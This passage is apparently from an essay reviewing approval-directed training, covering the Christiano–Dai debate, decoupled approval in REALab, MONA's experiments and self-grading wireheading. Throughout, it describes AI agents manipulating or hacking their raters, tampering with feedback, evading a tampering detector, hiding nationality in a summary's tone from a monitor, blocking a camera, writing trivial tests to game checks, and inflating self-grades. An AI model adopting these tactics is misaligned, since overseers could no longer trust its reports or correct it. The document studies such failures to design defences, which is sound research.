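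Developers might avoid this if the AI learned to win approval honestly before it learned to win it by deception. They could then stop changing its motives at the right moment. Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

He prefers to start from a desire to understand things. An AI that hated confusion and enjoyed working things out might come to take pride in telling people the truth, even when they didn't want to hear it. He calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It is his favourite plan, but he also says he hates it and expects it to fail. Real people's approval would still matter to the AI, since it has to want to share its insights with them, but he would balance that motive against others.

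This is a considerable retreat from Christiano's hope for an agent that helps people in ways they would approve of. Byrnes's pessimist argues that an AI motivated by immediate approval will be sycophantic, and that one motivated by eventual approval will brainwash people. Even an AI that took pride in being helpful might flatter its users, because most people don't consider it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. Byrnes himself concludes that trying to build Christiano's kind of helpful assistant is worse and harder than trying to build the truth-seeking one.

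On Byrnes's account, pride and status-seeking can be separated once a person has them, but both develop from the same rewards. An imagined overseer can stop an agent from manipulating the real one only if the agent has learned what the overseer values. If it has learned only how to impress the overseer, it will imagine an overseer who is impressed even by a manipulative plan.

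## Whether an action can change the rating it receives

When Arthur learns from examples, it relies on the ratings that people have entered rather than consulting an imagined mentor. Wei Dai disputed Christiano's claim that this Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh, arguing that it looked a lot like AIXI with a time horizon of one. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises the total reward it expects. With a horizon of one, it would maximise only the next reward. If a single action would seize the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings and record a perfect score, that agent would take it.

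Christiano agreed that a short horizon leaves some bad behaviour in place, but he found such an agent much less frightening because it would try to take over only if it could succeed in one step. Dai replied that a step may last a long time, since Hugh can enter a rating long after the action it refers to. Arthur could therefore cut the connection to the terminal immediately, take as long as it needed to gain control of the terminal, and then enter the maximum rating. Depending on what Arthur had learned about ratings, it might treat that as the rating for a single step.

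In Dai's other example, there is an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien set of values if he read it, and make him give Arthur high approval. Dai expected Arthur to show Hugh the argument, for essentially the same reason that one-step AIXI would.

### Four ratings of two actions

Christiano answered that an action can affect its rating in two ways. It determines which of Hugh's ratings applies, since Arthur gets the rating for the action it took. It may also change Hugh, and therefore every rating he gives. One-step AIXI counts both effects when it compares actions. Christiano said that Arthur does not count the change in Hugh in the action's favour.

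Christiano's example has two options: NULL, which leaves Hugh alone, and HACK, which changes Hugh's mind. Hugh can rate either action after Arthur takes either one, so there are four ratings. Christiano gave no figures, so the ones below are only illustrative.

| Who rates | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One-step AIXI compares the ratings it would receive. Hugh would enter 0.8 if it chose NULL and left him as he is, but the hacked Hugh would enter 1.0, so it chooses HACK.

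Arthur estimates what Hugh will say about each action, whichever one it takes. It does not yet know whether Hugh will be hacked when he answers, because that depends on what it is about to do. If Arthur expects to hack with probability p, its estimates are

NULL: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8 − 0.7p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

HACK has the higher estimate only if p is more than 0.7/1.6, or 0.4375, so Arthur's belief about whether it will hack Hugh is self-fulfilling if Arthur is certain either way. If Arthur is sure it won't hack him (p = 0), it estimates 0.8 for leaving him alone and 0.1 for HACK, so it leaves him alone. If it is sure it will (p = 1), the estimates are 0.1 and 1.0, and it hacks him.

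Christiano conceded that it was hard to know which would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine the outcome. He still thought Arthur was a different kind of agent from AIXI, which always hacks unless it can get the maximum reward in some other way. In his view, Arthur has no built-in incentive to take over, but it could create one by expecting to take over.

Dai was therefore right that this Arthur might hack Hugh, and Christiano was right that the perfect score afterwards would not be enough to make it do so. Hugh is protected by Arthur's expectation that it won't hack him, which is a weak safeguard because an Arthur that had hacked him before would have good reason to expect to do it again. Christiano also allowed that Arthur might manipulate Hugh because Hugh or an intruder approved of it, and he considered intruders the main remaining danger.

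### Taking the hack out of the rating

Christiano relied mainly on protections other than Arthur's self-prediction. One of the stronger ones was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. HACK then scores 0.1 and NULL scores 0.8 whatever Arthur expects to do, so Arthur never hacks. As in Demski's analogy with an agent that scores plans by its current program, the plan is judged by someone it has not yet altered. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes research on reward tampering and likewise lists counterfactual evaluation among the design conditions that remove an agent's incentive to tamper.

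This definition protects Hugh only from the action under consideration. If Arthur hacked Hugh yesterday, Hugh would still be hacked today even if Arthur did nothing more. Also, once Arthur has shown Hugh the argument, nobody can collect the rating Hugh would have given without it. If Arthur learns from the ratings Hugh enters, it would therefore have no examples of the right rating in the cases where it matters most, unless its developers asked Hugh beforehand or asked somebody the action had not affected.

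Christiano's other protection was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. If Arthur's output is a string of bits, each bit can count as an action. The problem returns if people want Arthur to propose whole plans, but he thought it would then be easier to handle, because they could watch the plan unfold and take other precautions.

Small actions help less if the damaging step is also small. Cutting the connection to the terminal might take one short command, even if the rest of Dai's takeover took months. Small actions are also hard for people to judge. Uesato and colleagues note that supervising a robot's motor commands is less natural than supervising its choice of where to go. They expect real applications of approval to use larger actions, and one of these could tamper with feedback by setting off a long sequence of smaller ones. A single chatbot reply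 could contain the whole of Dai's argument.

The phrase "approval-directed" now covers both sides of this dispute. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, uses it for an agent that aims to maximise the score its overseer gives after it acts. That is much closer to Dai's one-step AIXI than to Christiano's Arthur. Oesterheld notes that Christiano considers it crucial that the overseer observes only the action, not its consequences. This rule would stop an agent from winning approval with a staged result, but not with the argument that converts Hugh, because the argument changes him even if he never sees a result.

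### Asking about a different action

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a way to train an agent on ratings that it could tamper with. They introduce the idea through a simpler method, in which the agent describes a proposed action to its supervisor and acts only after she has scored the proposal. The action cannot corrupt its own score, because the score came first. They consider this method impractical because the agent has to wait for her before every step.

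Their method, decoupled approval, lets the supervisor answer later. It does this by asking her about a different action from the one the agent took:

1. The agent observes the situation, s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy. It also draws a query k from the same policy, independently of a. If the policy gives some option a 60% chance, each draw has a 60% chance of producing that option.
3. It carries out a, which leads to a new situation, s′.
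4. The supervisor rates k as something the agent could have done in s. Her true rating is δ(s, k), but the agent may receive a different number, d, if a tampered with the feedback.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy according to d, and changes the probability of k rather than of a.

The adjustment in the last step is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇log π(k|s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α sets the size of the step, and ∇log π(k|s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The ordinary version of this algorithm, known as policy gradient, is identical except that k is always the same as a. Both versions set γ to 0, since approval is supposed to cover long-term consequences already.

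When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their work, they described decoupled approval as closely related to approval-direction and to "counterfactual oracles". A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system trained only on answers that no supervisor sees, so it cannot earn reward by influencing the reader. Decoupled approval is also meant to separate reward from influence, but without hiding anything from the supervisor.

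In his exchange with Dai, Christiano had described a case that shows why it can work. Action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose he normally gives X 0.5 and Y 0.6, and the policy chooses each half the time. With separate draws, four combinations are equally likely.

| Action taken | Action Hugh rates | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.7 |
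| X | Y | 0.8 |
| Y | X | 0.5 |
| Y | Y | 0.6 |

In ordinary training, Hugh rates only the action taken. X gets 0.7 and Y gets 0.6, so the agent learns to do X and inflate its ratings. With decoupling, X gets an average of 0.6 and Y an average of 0.7, so the agent learns to do Y. Inflation still occurs, but it raises both averages by 0.1. If the policy chose X 90% of the time, the averages would be 0.68 and 0.78, still 0.1 apart. Christiano's Arthur would also choose Y, because Y has the higher expected rating whatever Arthur believes about itself.

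Uesato and colleagues prove that this works for any tampering that adds the same amount to the rating of every query. If c is the amount added in the new situation s′, the average adjustment is proportional to

E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

where E stands for the average over the two draws. The first term is the adjustment that the algorithm would make with honest ratings. The second is zero. The probabilities of all the actions have to add up to one, so a constant reward for every query, weighted by how often each query comes up, pushes the policy in no direction at all. The proof can separate c from k like this only because the agent drew them independently. In ordinary training, c is large precisely when the query is the tampering action, and the extra reward goes to that action.

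The proof holds even if the supervisor neither notices the tampering nor disapproves of it. This is a considerable advantage, because nobody can list every way a capable agent might tamper. But the cancellation holds only on average. If tampering sometimes added a thousand points to a rating, individual adjustments would still vary widely, and the agent would need many more of them to learn.

Separate draws can also leave the query dependent on the tampering, as Uesato and colleagues found with Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They built a toy problem in which the desired action had a true approval of 1, the tampering action had a true approval of 0, and tampering added 10 to the next rating. The draws were independent at any one moment, but both came from a policy that kept changing during training. When the policy favoured tampering, the agent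 tampered more often and also sent more queries about tampering, so those queries tended to coincide with inflated ratings.

They corrected this by making larger adjustments for queries that the policy was less likely to produce. With the correction, the agent's estimates favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs from random starting points. Without it, the estimates reached that level in 15 runs, and they did so in none when the agent always asked about the action it had taken.

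### The experiment with movable feedback

The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. The agent receives feedback as a number, which is the distance between two blocks on the floor. It can push or throw these blocks. Moving one distorts only the next number, while moving the other distorts every later number.

The agent had to collect apples within a time limit. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 was behind a door, which opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first.

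Uesato and colleagues simulated the approval instead of collecting it from humans. They first trained an agent with secure feedback, which it could not alter by moving blocks, and then used that agent's estimates of how good each move was as the approval. These estimates did not reward or penalize tampering in itself. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The results below are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, and the return is the total value of the apples collected.

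| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning, not decoupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval, policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent learned to move the blocks and collected almost no apples. The agent with secure feedback had no incentive to tamper but still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so 6% is roughly the baseline rate. Decoupled policy gradient matched that rate.

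Most of the improvement over standard training came from having agents learn from approval of each action on its own, with no regard to later ratings. These agents tampered far less even without decoupling, mainly because they had no incentive to look for the blocks. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by a little over half for Q-learning agents and by two-thirds for policy-gradient agents.

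Two runs are few, but the tampering rates of the approval agents differed by less than 3% between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain these reductions. Chance could explain the rise in returns for policy gradient, because the rise was only 0.3 and returns could differ by nearly 1 between seeds.

Uesato and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of punishing tampering. They trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering when they tested it on a separate agent, and then penalised a standard agent whenever the detector fired. Like Turner's evaluation-child, the agent eventually found a weakness in its judge that nobody had planned for, by learning to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and did so undetected in 46% of episodes.

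Decoupling showed no benefit in a second task. The researchers had trained the simulated approver to avoid tampering, and every agent that learned from its approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling may add little when an overseer already recognises tampering and marks it down, so its value lies in cases where she doesn't recognise it.

The experiment answers only part of Dai's objection, because REALab has no equivalent of the argument that converts Hugh. The agent could alter the record of a rating by moving the blocks, but it could not change how the approver rated actions, since the approver was a network the researchers had trained in advance.

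### Hacks that favour themselves

In the HACK example, that argument raises Hugh's rating of HACK from 0.1 to 1.0 and lowers his rating of NULL from 0.8 to 0.1, so he now rates HACK above NULL. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, because the actions increase the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that such actions break the assumption behind their proof, and that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

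Suppose the ratings are the four from the HACK example and the policy hacks Hugh with probability p. Because the query is a separate draw, the probability that Hugh has been hacked when he answers it is also p, whichever action it is about. The average rating is therefore 0.8 − 0.7p for queries about NULL and 0.1 + 0.9p for queries about HACK. These are the same estimates that Arthur made, and they cross at the same point, 0.4375, but p is now how often the policy hacks rather than what an agent believes about itself.

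If the policy starts below that point, decoupled training makes hacking rarer, which lowers p and widens the advantage of NULL, until hacking almost disappears. If the policy starts above it, decoupled training makes hacking more common until the agent always hacks. Without decoupling, HACK gets 1.0 and NULL gets 0.8 from the start, so training favours hacking however rare it is at first.

A new policy that rarely finds a hack by chance would usually start out safe, so Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee might still hold with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step. They suspect this helps explain their results in REALab, where the assumption did not strictly hold either.

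The threshold for "rare enough" is D/(D + G), where D is how much higher the unhacked Hugh rates NULL than HACK, and G is how much higher the hacked Hugh rates HACK than NULL. In the example, D is 0.7 and G is 0.9. If the hack could make the terminal record a rating of 100, G would be 99.9 and the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. Developers could prevent this by refusing any rating outside the normal scale. With G at 0.9, if Hugh barely recognised the hack as harmful and rated it 0.75 beforehand, D would be only 0.05 and the threshold would fall to about 5%. Whether this happens depends on Hugh's understanding of what he is asked to rate, which is where Turner's argument begins.

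The problem is worse when the query itself hacks Hugh. To ask him about a piece of text, developers would normally show it to him. If the text is the argument that converts people, reading it hacks him before he answers, whether or not the agent also used it as its action. Queries about HACK would then always get 1.0, queries about NULL would never get more than 0.8, and training would favour hacking from any starting point. Drawing the query separately or asking Hugh before the agent acts would not prevent this.

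The firm with the missing invoices has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the agent reports the gaps, and the training system asks the supervisor how she would have rated falsified books. She gives them a zero if the question says that the agent would make up forty invoice numbers, but a nine if it shows her only the finished summary page, even though nobody has handed in any falsified books. The protection depends on describing the action in a way that tells her what matters about it without misleading her. REALab needed no such description because each query was one of the avatar's possible moves.

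Even with an honest description, the supervisor's job is harder because, as Uesato and colleagues note, she has to work out what an action would have led to without seeing it happen. She can check a report of forty gaps that she has just received against the statements, but to rate another report that the assistant might have written, she has to imagine both the report and its effects.

### Later work, and what would settle the point

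Later research took up parts of this programme. *MONA* (2025), which cites the decoupled approval paper, combines approval based on an action's expected future effects with training that optimises only for immediate reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a language model's action includes its own rating. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward, and in another, the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

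When Llama's own grades served as its reward, its rewards for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. A version trained only on the external measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. On the same task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The models were therefore overconfident even when their grades did not affect the reward, and control over the reward added about 0.37. The effect was much smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic even while it inflated its grades.

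Giving itself a high grade is the simplest way for a model to raise its own rating. The remedy that Africa and Ting tested was to replace the self-grade in the reward with an external score that the model could not influence. Decoupled approval is meant for cases where no such score exists. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

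A better test of decoupling would use a hack that changes the raters' judgement in its own favour. Simulated users like those in the experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues could serve as the raters without risk to anyone. Researchers could start training from policies that hack at different rates, with and without decoupling, and have raters whom the model had never influenced judge the results. If the threshold account is right, decoupled training should eliminate the hack when it starts out rare and entrench it when it starts out common, while ordinary training should entrench it in both cases. If decoupled training also entrenched rare hacks, the most likely explanation would be that the queries themselves were misleading the raters.

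Christiano's case of X and Y could be used to test trained models. Researchers could lead a model to believe that X will make its overseer raise every rating by 0.2, but that the overseer prefers Y by 0.1. Invented documents like those Højmark and colleagues used might instil those beliefs. A model that chooses the action with the higher resulting rating should take X, which would earn 0.7 compared with Y's 0.6, while a model that follows its overseer's judgement of the actions should take Y.

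## Whether the agent plans ahead for later ratings

An agent that doesn't manipulate its current rating can still act now to make later ratings high. Suppose the firm gives its assistant two jobs. In the first week, the assistant designs the summary page that the supervisor will use to rate the books, and in the second it does the books. Only a detailed page would show her which payments have no invoice, and she slightly prefers it to a vague one. With the detailed page, the best the assistant can do in the second week is report the missing invoices and get a six, but with the vague page it can make up invoice numbers and get a nine.

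| Page designed in the first week | Rating of the page | Best rating in the second week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Vague | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Training on the total favours the vague page, even though the supervisor rated the pages in the right order and nobody interfered with those ratings. If later rewards have weight γ, the detailed page totals 8 + 6γ and the vague page totals 7 + 9γ, so the vague page scores higher whenever γ is above one third. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so that only the feedback on an action reinforces that action, and the detailed page scores higher, by 8 to 7.

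Myopic training can still produce an assistant that acts for the future. Asking the bank for missing statements, for example, achieves nothing this week, but the supervisor can rate the request highly now because she knows the statements will be useful later. This is non-myopic approval, in which the overseer forecasts how useful an action will be later and gives that forecast as immediate feedback. The assistant can then carry out long projects by relying on the supervisor's foresight. If she sees no reason to rate the vague page above the detailed one, she doesn't have to work out what the vague page is for.

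### From ordinary reinforcement learning to MONA

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or *MONA*. Rohin Shah, the senior author, had earlier debated Turner about grader-optimization. The team says Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar aim, and it made that aim precise enough to test.

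Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected γ-weighted sum of present and later rewards. In state sᵢ, MONA looks instead for the action a that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, the agent acts through whole episodes as usual. The algorithm then cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and treats every step as an episode of its own.

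The approval may come from a person, a model of human preferences or another AI system. Farquhar and colleagues allow overseers to take far longer to rate a step than the agent took to perform it, and even to commission a research project first. Their main restriction is that the approval should not be based on the actual outcome of the agent's action.

Rating every step does not by itself stop a model from planning ahead for later ratings. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said on Daniel Filan's podcast that developers who rate the individual steps of a model's reasoning often still train it on the sum of those ratings. A model trained this way learns steps that look good and also set up high ratings later.

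### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the methods as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. In their diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and the incentive exists when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward the agent is maximising.

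In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Every state produces a reward that counts towards the agent's total, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step onwards. Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count when the agent chooses an action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing after them.

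Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy in a single reply. The agent can also still gain approval by showing Hugh the argument that converts him, as in Wei Dai's example. But MONA removes the reward for converting him gradually over ten conversations, each of which gains the agent nothing by itself.

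The theorem concerns incentives, and a myopic agent could still stumble into a plan that pays off later. The researchers give an example in which looking further ahead makes the result worse. Lindner described it to Filan with rewards roughly like these:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total of first two | Total of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | −9 | 91 |
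| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, which happens to be the best. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower one and ends with −91. The first step of a long reward hack could also happen to look good on its own. Lindner said the team had not found assumptions it was happy with that would rule this out. He thinks this will be rare, because preparations for a hack usually look strange to people who expect the task to be done in a normal way.

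### Three tests of the method

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the first two, both methods used the same step-by-step ratings, so the results differ only because ordinary training lets later ratings reinforce earlier actions.

The first environment resembles the firm's summary page. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The copy being trained then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have improved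 it little.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a list-sorting program, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less training reward, but their programs did better on thorough tests that neither method's models had seen.

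Filan asked why the MONA model did not write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that judged correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making the second step easier, and the slightly higher scores for thorough tests may have discouraged trivial ones. If an overseer rated good and bad preparation equally, the model's existing tendencies would determine which it chose.

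The second environment involved loan applications. In the first step, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. In the second, the model saw only its summary and accepted or rejected the application. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

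MONA came close to that limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. Both models had monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not change. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income.

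The experiment shows that reward for the final decision can produce a hidden code between two steps, but it doesn't show that pressure from a monitor makes the code hidden. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used tone instead. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

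The third environment was a four-by-four grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But each box earns 1 point, so an agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. To set the approval, the researchers calculated how much reward a well-behaved agent, which pushes in only one box, would go on to earn from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so the move gets no extra approval.

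With a planning horizon of one step, the trained agent did what the designers wanted. As the researchers lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 steps, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where doing so took few moves. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without cheating. This range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps its shortest hack takes.

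The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. The researchers also started MONA from an agent that already cheated every time, and the agent stopped cheating. MONA therefore changed what training reinforced and did not merely keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

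### When the outcome gets back into the approval

The protection depends on how the overseer makes her forecast. She could improve it by observing what happens, and Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, and the model being trained gained nothing from its own later decisions.

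Reward hacking returned quickly. The model learned to express nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without being trained to. The approval immediately gave the first step the reward that would otherwise have come later. A short horizon removes the incentive to prepare a hack only if the approval doesn't include the reward from the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column gives the main weakness of each.

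| How the overseer forms the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines how she would finish the task herself after this action | The agent learns only steps that she could follow up herself |
| Predicts how useful the action will be, without seeing what the agent does next | She may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from a hack |
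| Finishes the task herself and uses the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second way to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It is also the closest to Christiano's proposal.

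Christiano doubted that overseers could keep to this. In another exchange, Dai assumed that an overseer would approve of an action only if she could foresee its good consequences herself. Christiano answered that this would waste much of what the agent knows. If past data show that a kind of action works but the overseer can't see why, an agent that depends on her understanding has no reason to take it. She will therefore be tempted to approve of it because similar actions have worked before. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning too important to give up, but conceded that it brings the danger back even if she never sees the outcome of the action she is rating.

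Dai illustrated the danger with someone who protects a computer network and has an imperfect detector of attacks. One of the measures they try happens to mislead the detector into reporting no attack during an attack. Because this measure appears to work, they do more of the same. Dai's point was that people make this mistake even when no AI is involved.

Judging actions by a track record is a delayed form of outcome feedback. Suppose the loan model's overseer notices, after a thousand applications, that summaries with a decided tone tend to lead to correct decisions, and she starts to approve of that tone. She gives each approval before the decision it concerns, so she has kept to the rule against using an action's own outcome. But the reward for the hidden code now reaches the first step through her memory, much as it did through the frozen copy, and the model would probably learn the code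 again. Unlike direct outcome feedback, a track record can only favour what has already worked several times, so it could strengthen a routine deception but not a first attempt to seize control.

An overseer's forecast can cause the same problem even without a track record. Filan raised with Lindner an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made to myopic training in 2020. In the example, an AI is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. She correctly foresees that it will sell well but doesn't realise that it will sell as propaganda for AI. Her approval then rewards the first step of a plan she would reject if she understood it.

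Filan distinguished three kinds of overseer. One who can't foresee that a preparation will pay off has no reason to approve of it, and one who foresees both the payoff and the trick behind it will disapprove. The dangerous overseer foresees the payoff but not the trick. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination would be uncommon in people, who usually forecast a result by imagining how it will come about. Filan's counterexample was an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the target will probably be met but can't imagine how. Many ordinary plans involve this kind of delegation, so the dangerous case is harder to dismiss than Lindner suggests.

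### The price of relying on the overseer's foresight

Like Christiano's proposed agent, a MONA agent will not learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think it would be difficult or impossible to get such a move from MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

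Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging than it sounds. Lee did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and the commentators soon began to understand it. People find some of the openings that Go programs introduced harder to accept, but about ten moves of play, in a game of about 200, can often show their merit. Lindner similarly finds research proposals much easier to judge than to invent. An overseer can train an agent that is better than she is if she can recognise good ideas she would never have had.

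The mathematics supports a modest version of this. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after each action, MONA produces an agent that earns at least as much as the expert from any position, because it always chooses the action that leaves the expert best placed to continue. If the approval comes instead from a player that earns as much of the stated reward as possible, MONA produces an agent that does the same. In the grid with the camera, such a player blocks the camera, and its forecasts would teach the agent to do so too. Approval based on accurate forecasts of a faulty reward is therefore as dangerous as training on that reward directly.

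The trade-off therefore depends on how good the reward is. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so any strategy MONA fails to learn is a real loss. In the programming experiment, the reward was faulty and the strategies MONA failed to learn were the harmful ones, so the MONA model was better at the actual task. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable where people can neither measure outcomes well nor trust themselves to judge every step the agent takes.

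Developers can choose how long a step lasts, and a longer step gives the agent more room both to find good strategies and to hide bad ones. Lindner suggested making each step as long as possible without letting the agent cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. A research agent might work for an hour before its overseer judges its approach, whereas in ordinary training it would work for a day and be judged on the result. For a very capable agent, a safe step could be too short to be useful.

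Collecting approval is also expensive, and Lindner thought the expense would probably outweigh anything myopic training saves on computing. Christiano had told Dai that developers could afford an overseer that cost ten times as much to run as the agent if it rated fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. They would then have to train a model to predict the missing ratings.

### Use since 2025, and a decisive test

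Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even a few hidden failures would be intolerable. They thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. Lindner pointed out that ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA in one respect, because it usually rewards each response separately. The choice between the two methods matters for agents trained over many steps.

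Training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that sends ransomware to make money and learns through ordinary training to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer saw some use for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out DeepMind's safety strategy, recommends monitoring AI systems during training but cautions against using the monitor as a training signal.

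Heath, an independent researcher, kept the camera environment but replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, built from two simple models. One model estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In his best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

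That is weak evidence for safety, as Heath says, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of them used a single random seed. His learned approval also has to be trained on examples of hacking, whereas MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't recognise a hack. The pilot doesn't show whether an imperfect learned overseer can train a competent agent without the hack returning.

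Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see a realistic demonstration, with an agent that people would want to build. His team had tried more complex tasks, but the language models of the time were too poor at them for training to get started. Filan proposed an easier way to test how much MONA limits performance. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement of each position as the approval, and see how far the program surpassed the amateur.

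A test of the safety claim would have to vary what the overseer knows. Researchers could train the same agent on a long task with a known hack, using three groups of overseers. The first would see only each proposed step, the second would also see how well similar steps had worked before, and the third would see the outcome. Researchers could then swap a hidden detail, as with the applicants' nationality, to find out which agents had learned the hack. If only the third group's agents had learned it, overseers could safely consider how well similar steps had worked, and myopic training would have smaller drawbacks than Christiano feared. If the second group's agents had learned it too, developers would have to choose between overseers who ignore what has worked and agents that prepare for later ratings despite myopic training.

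## Which motivation training on approval produces

Even sound ratings do not determine what a model wants. If the supervisor checks the bank statements every time, assistants with different motives all report the missing invoices and receive the same rating of eight.

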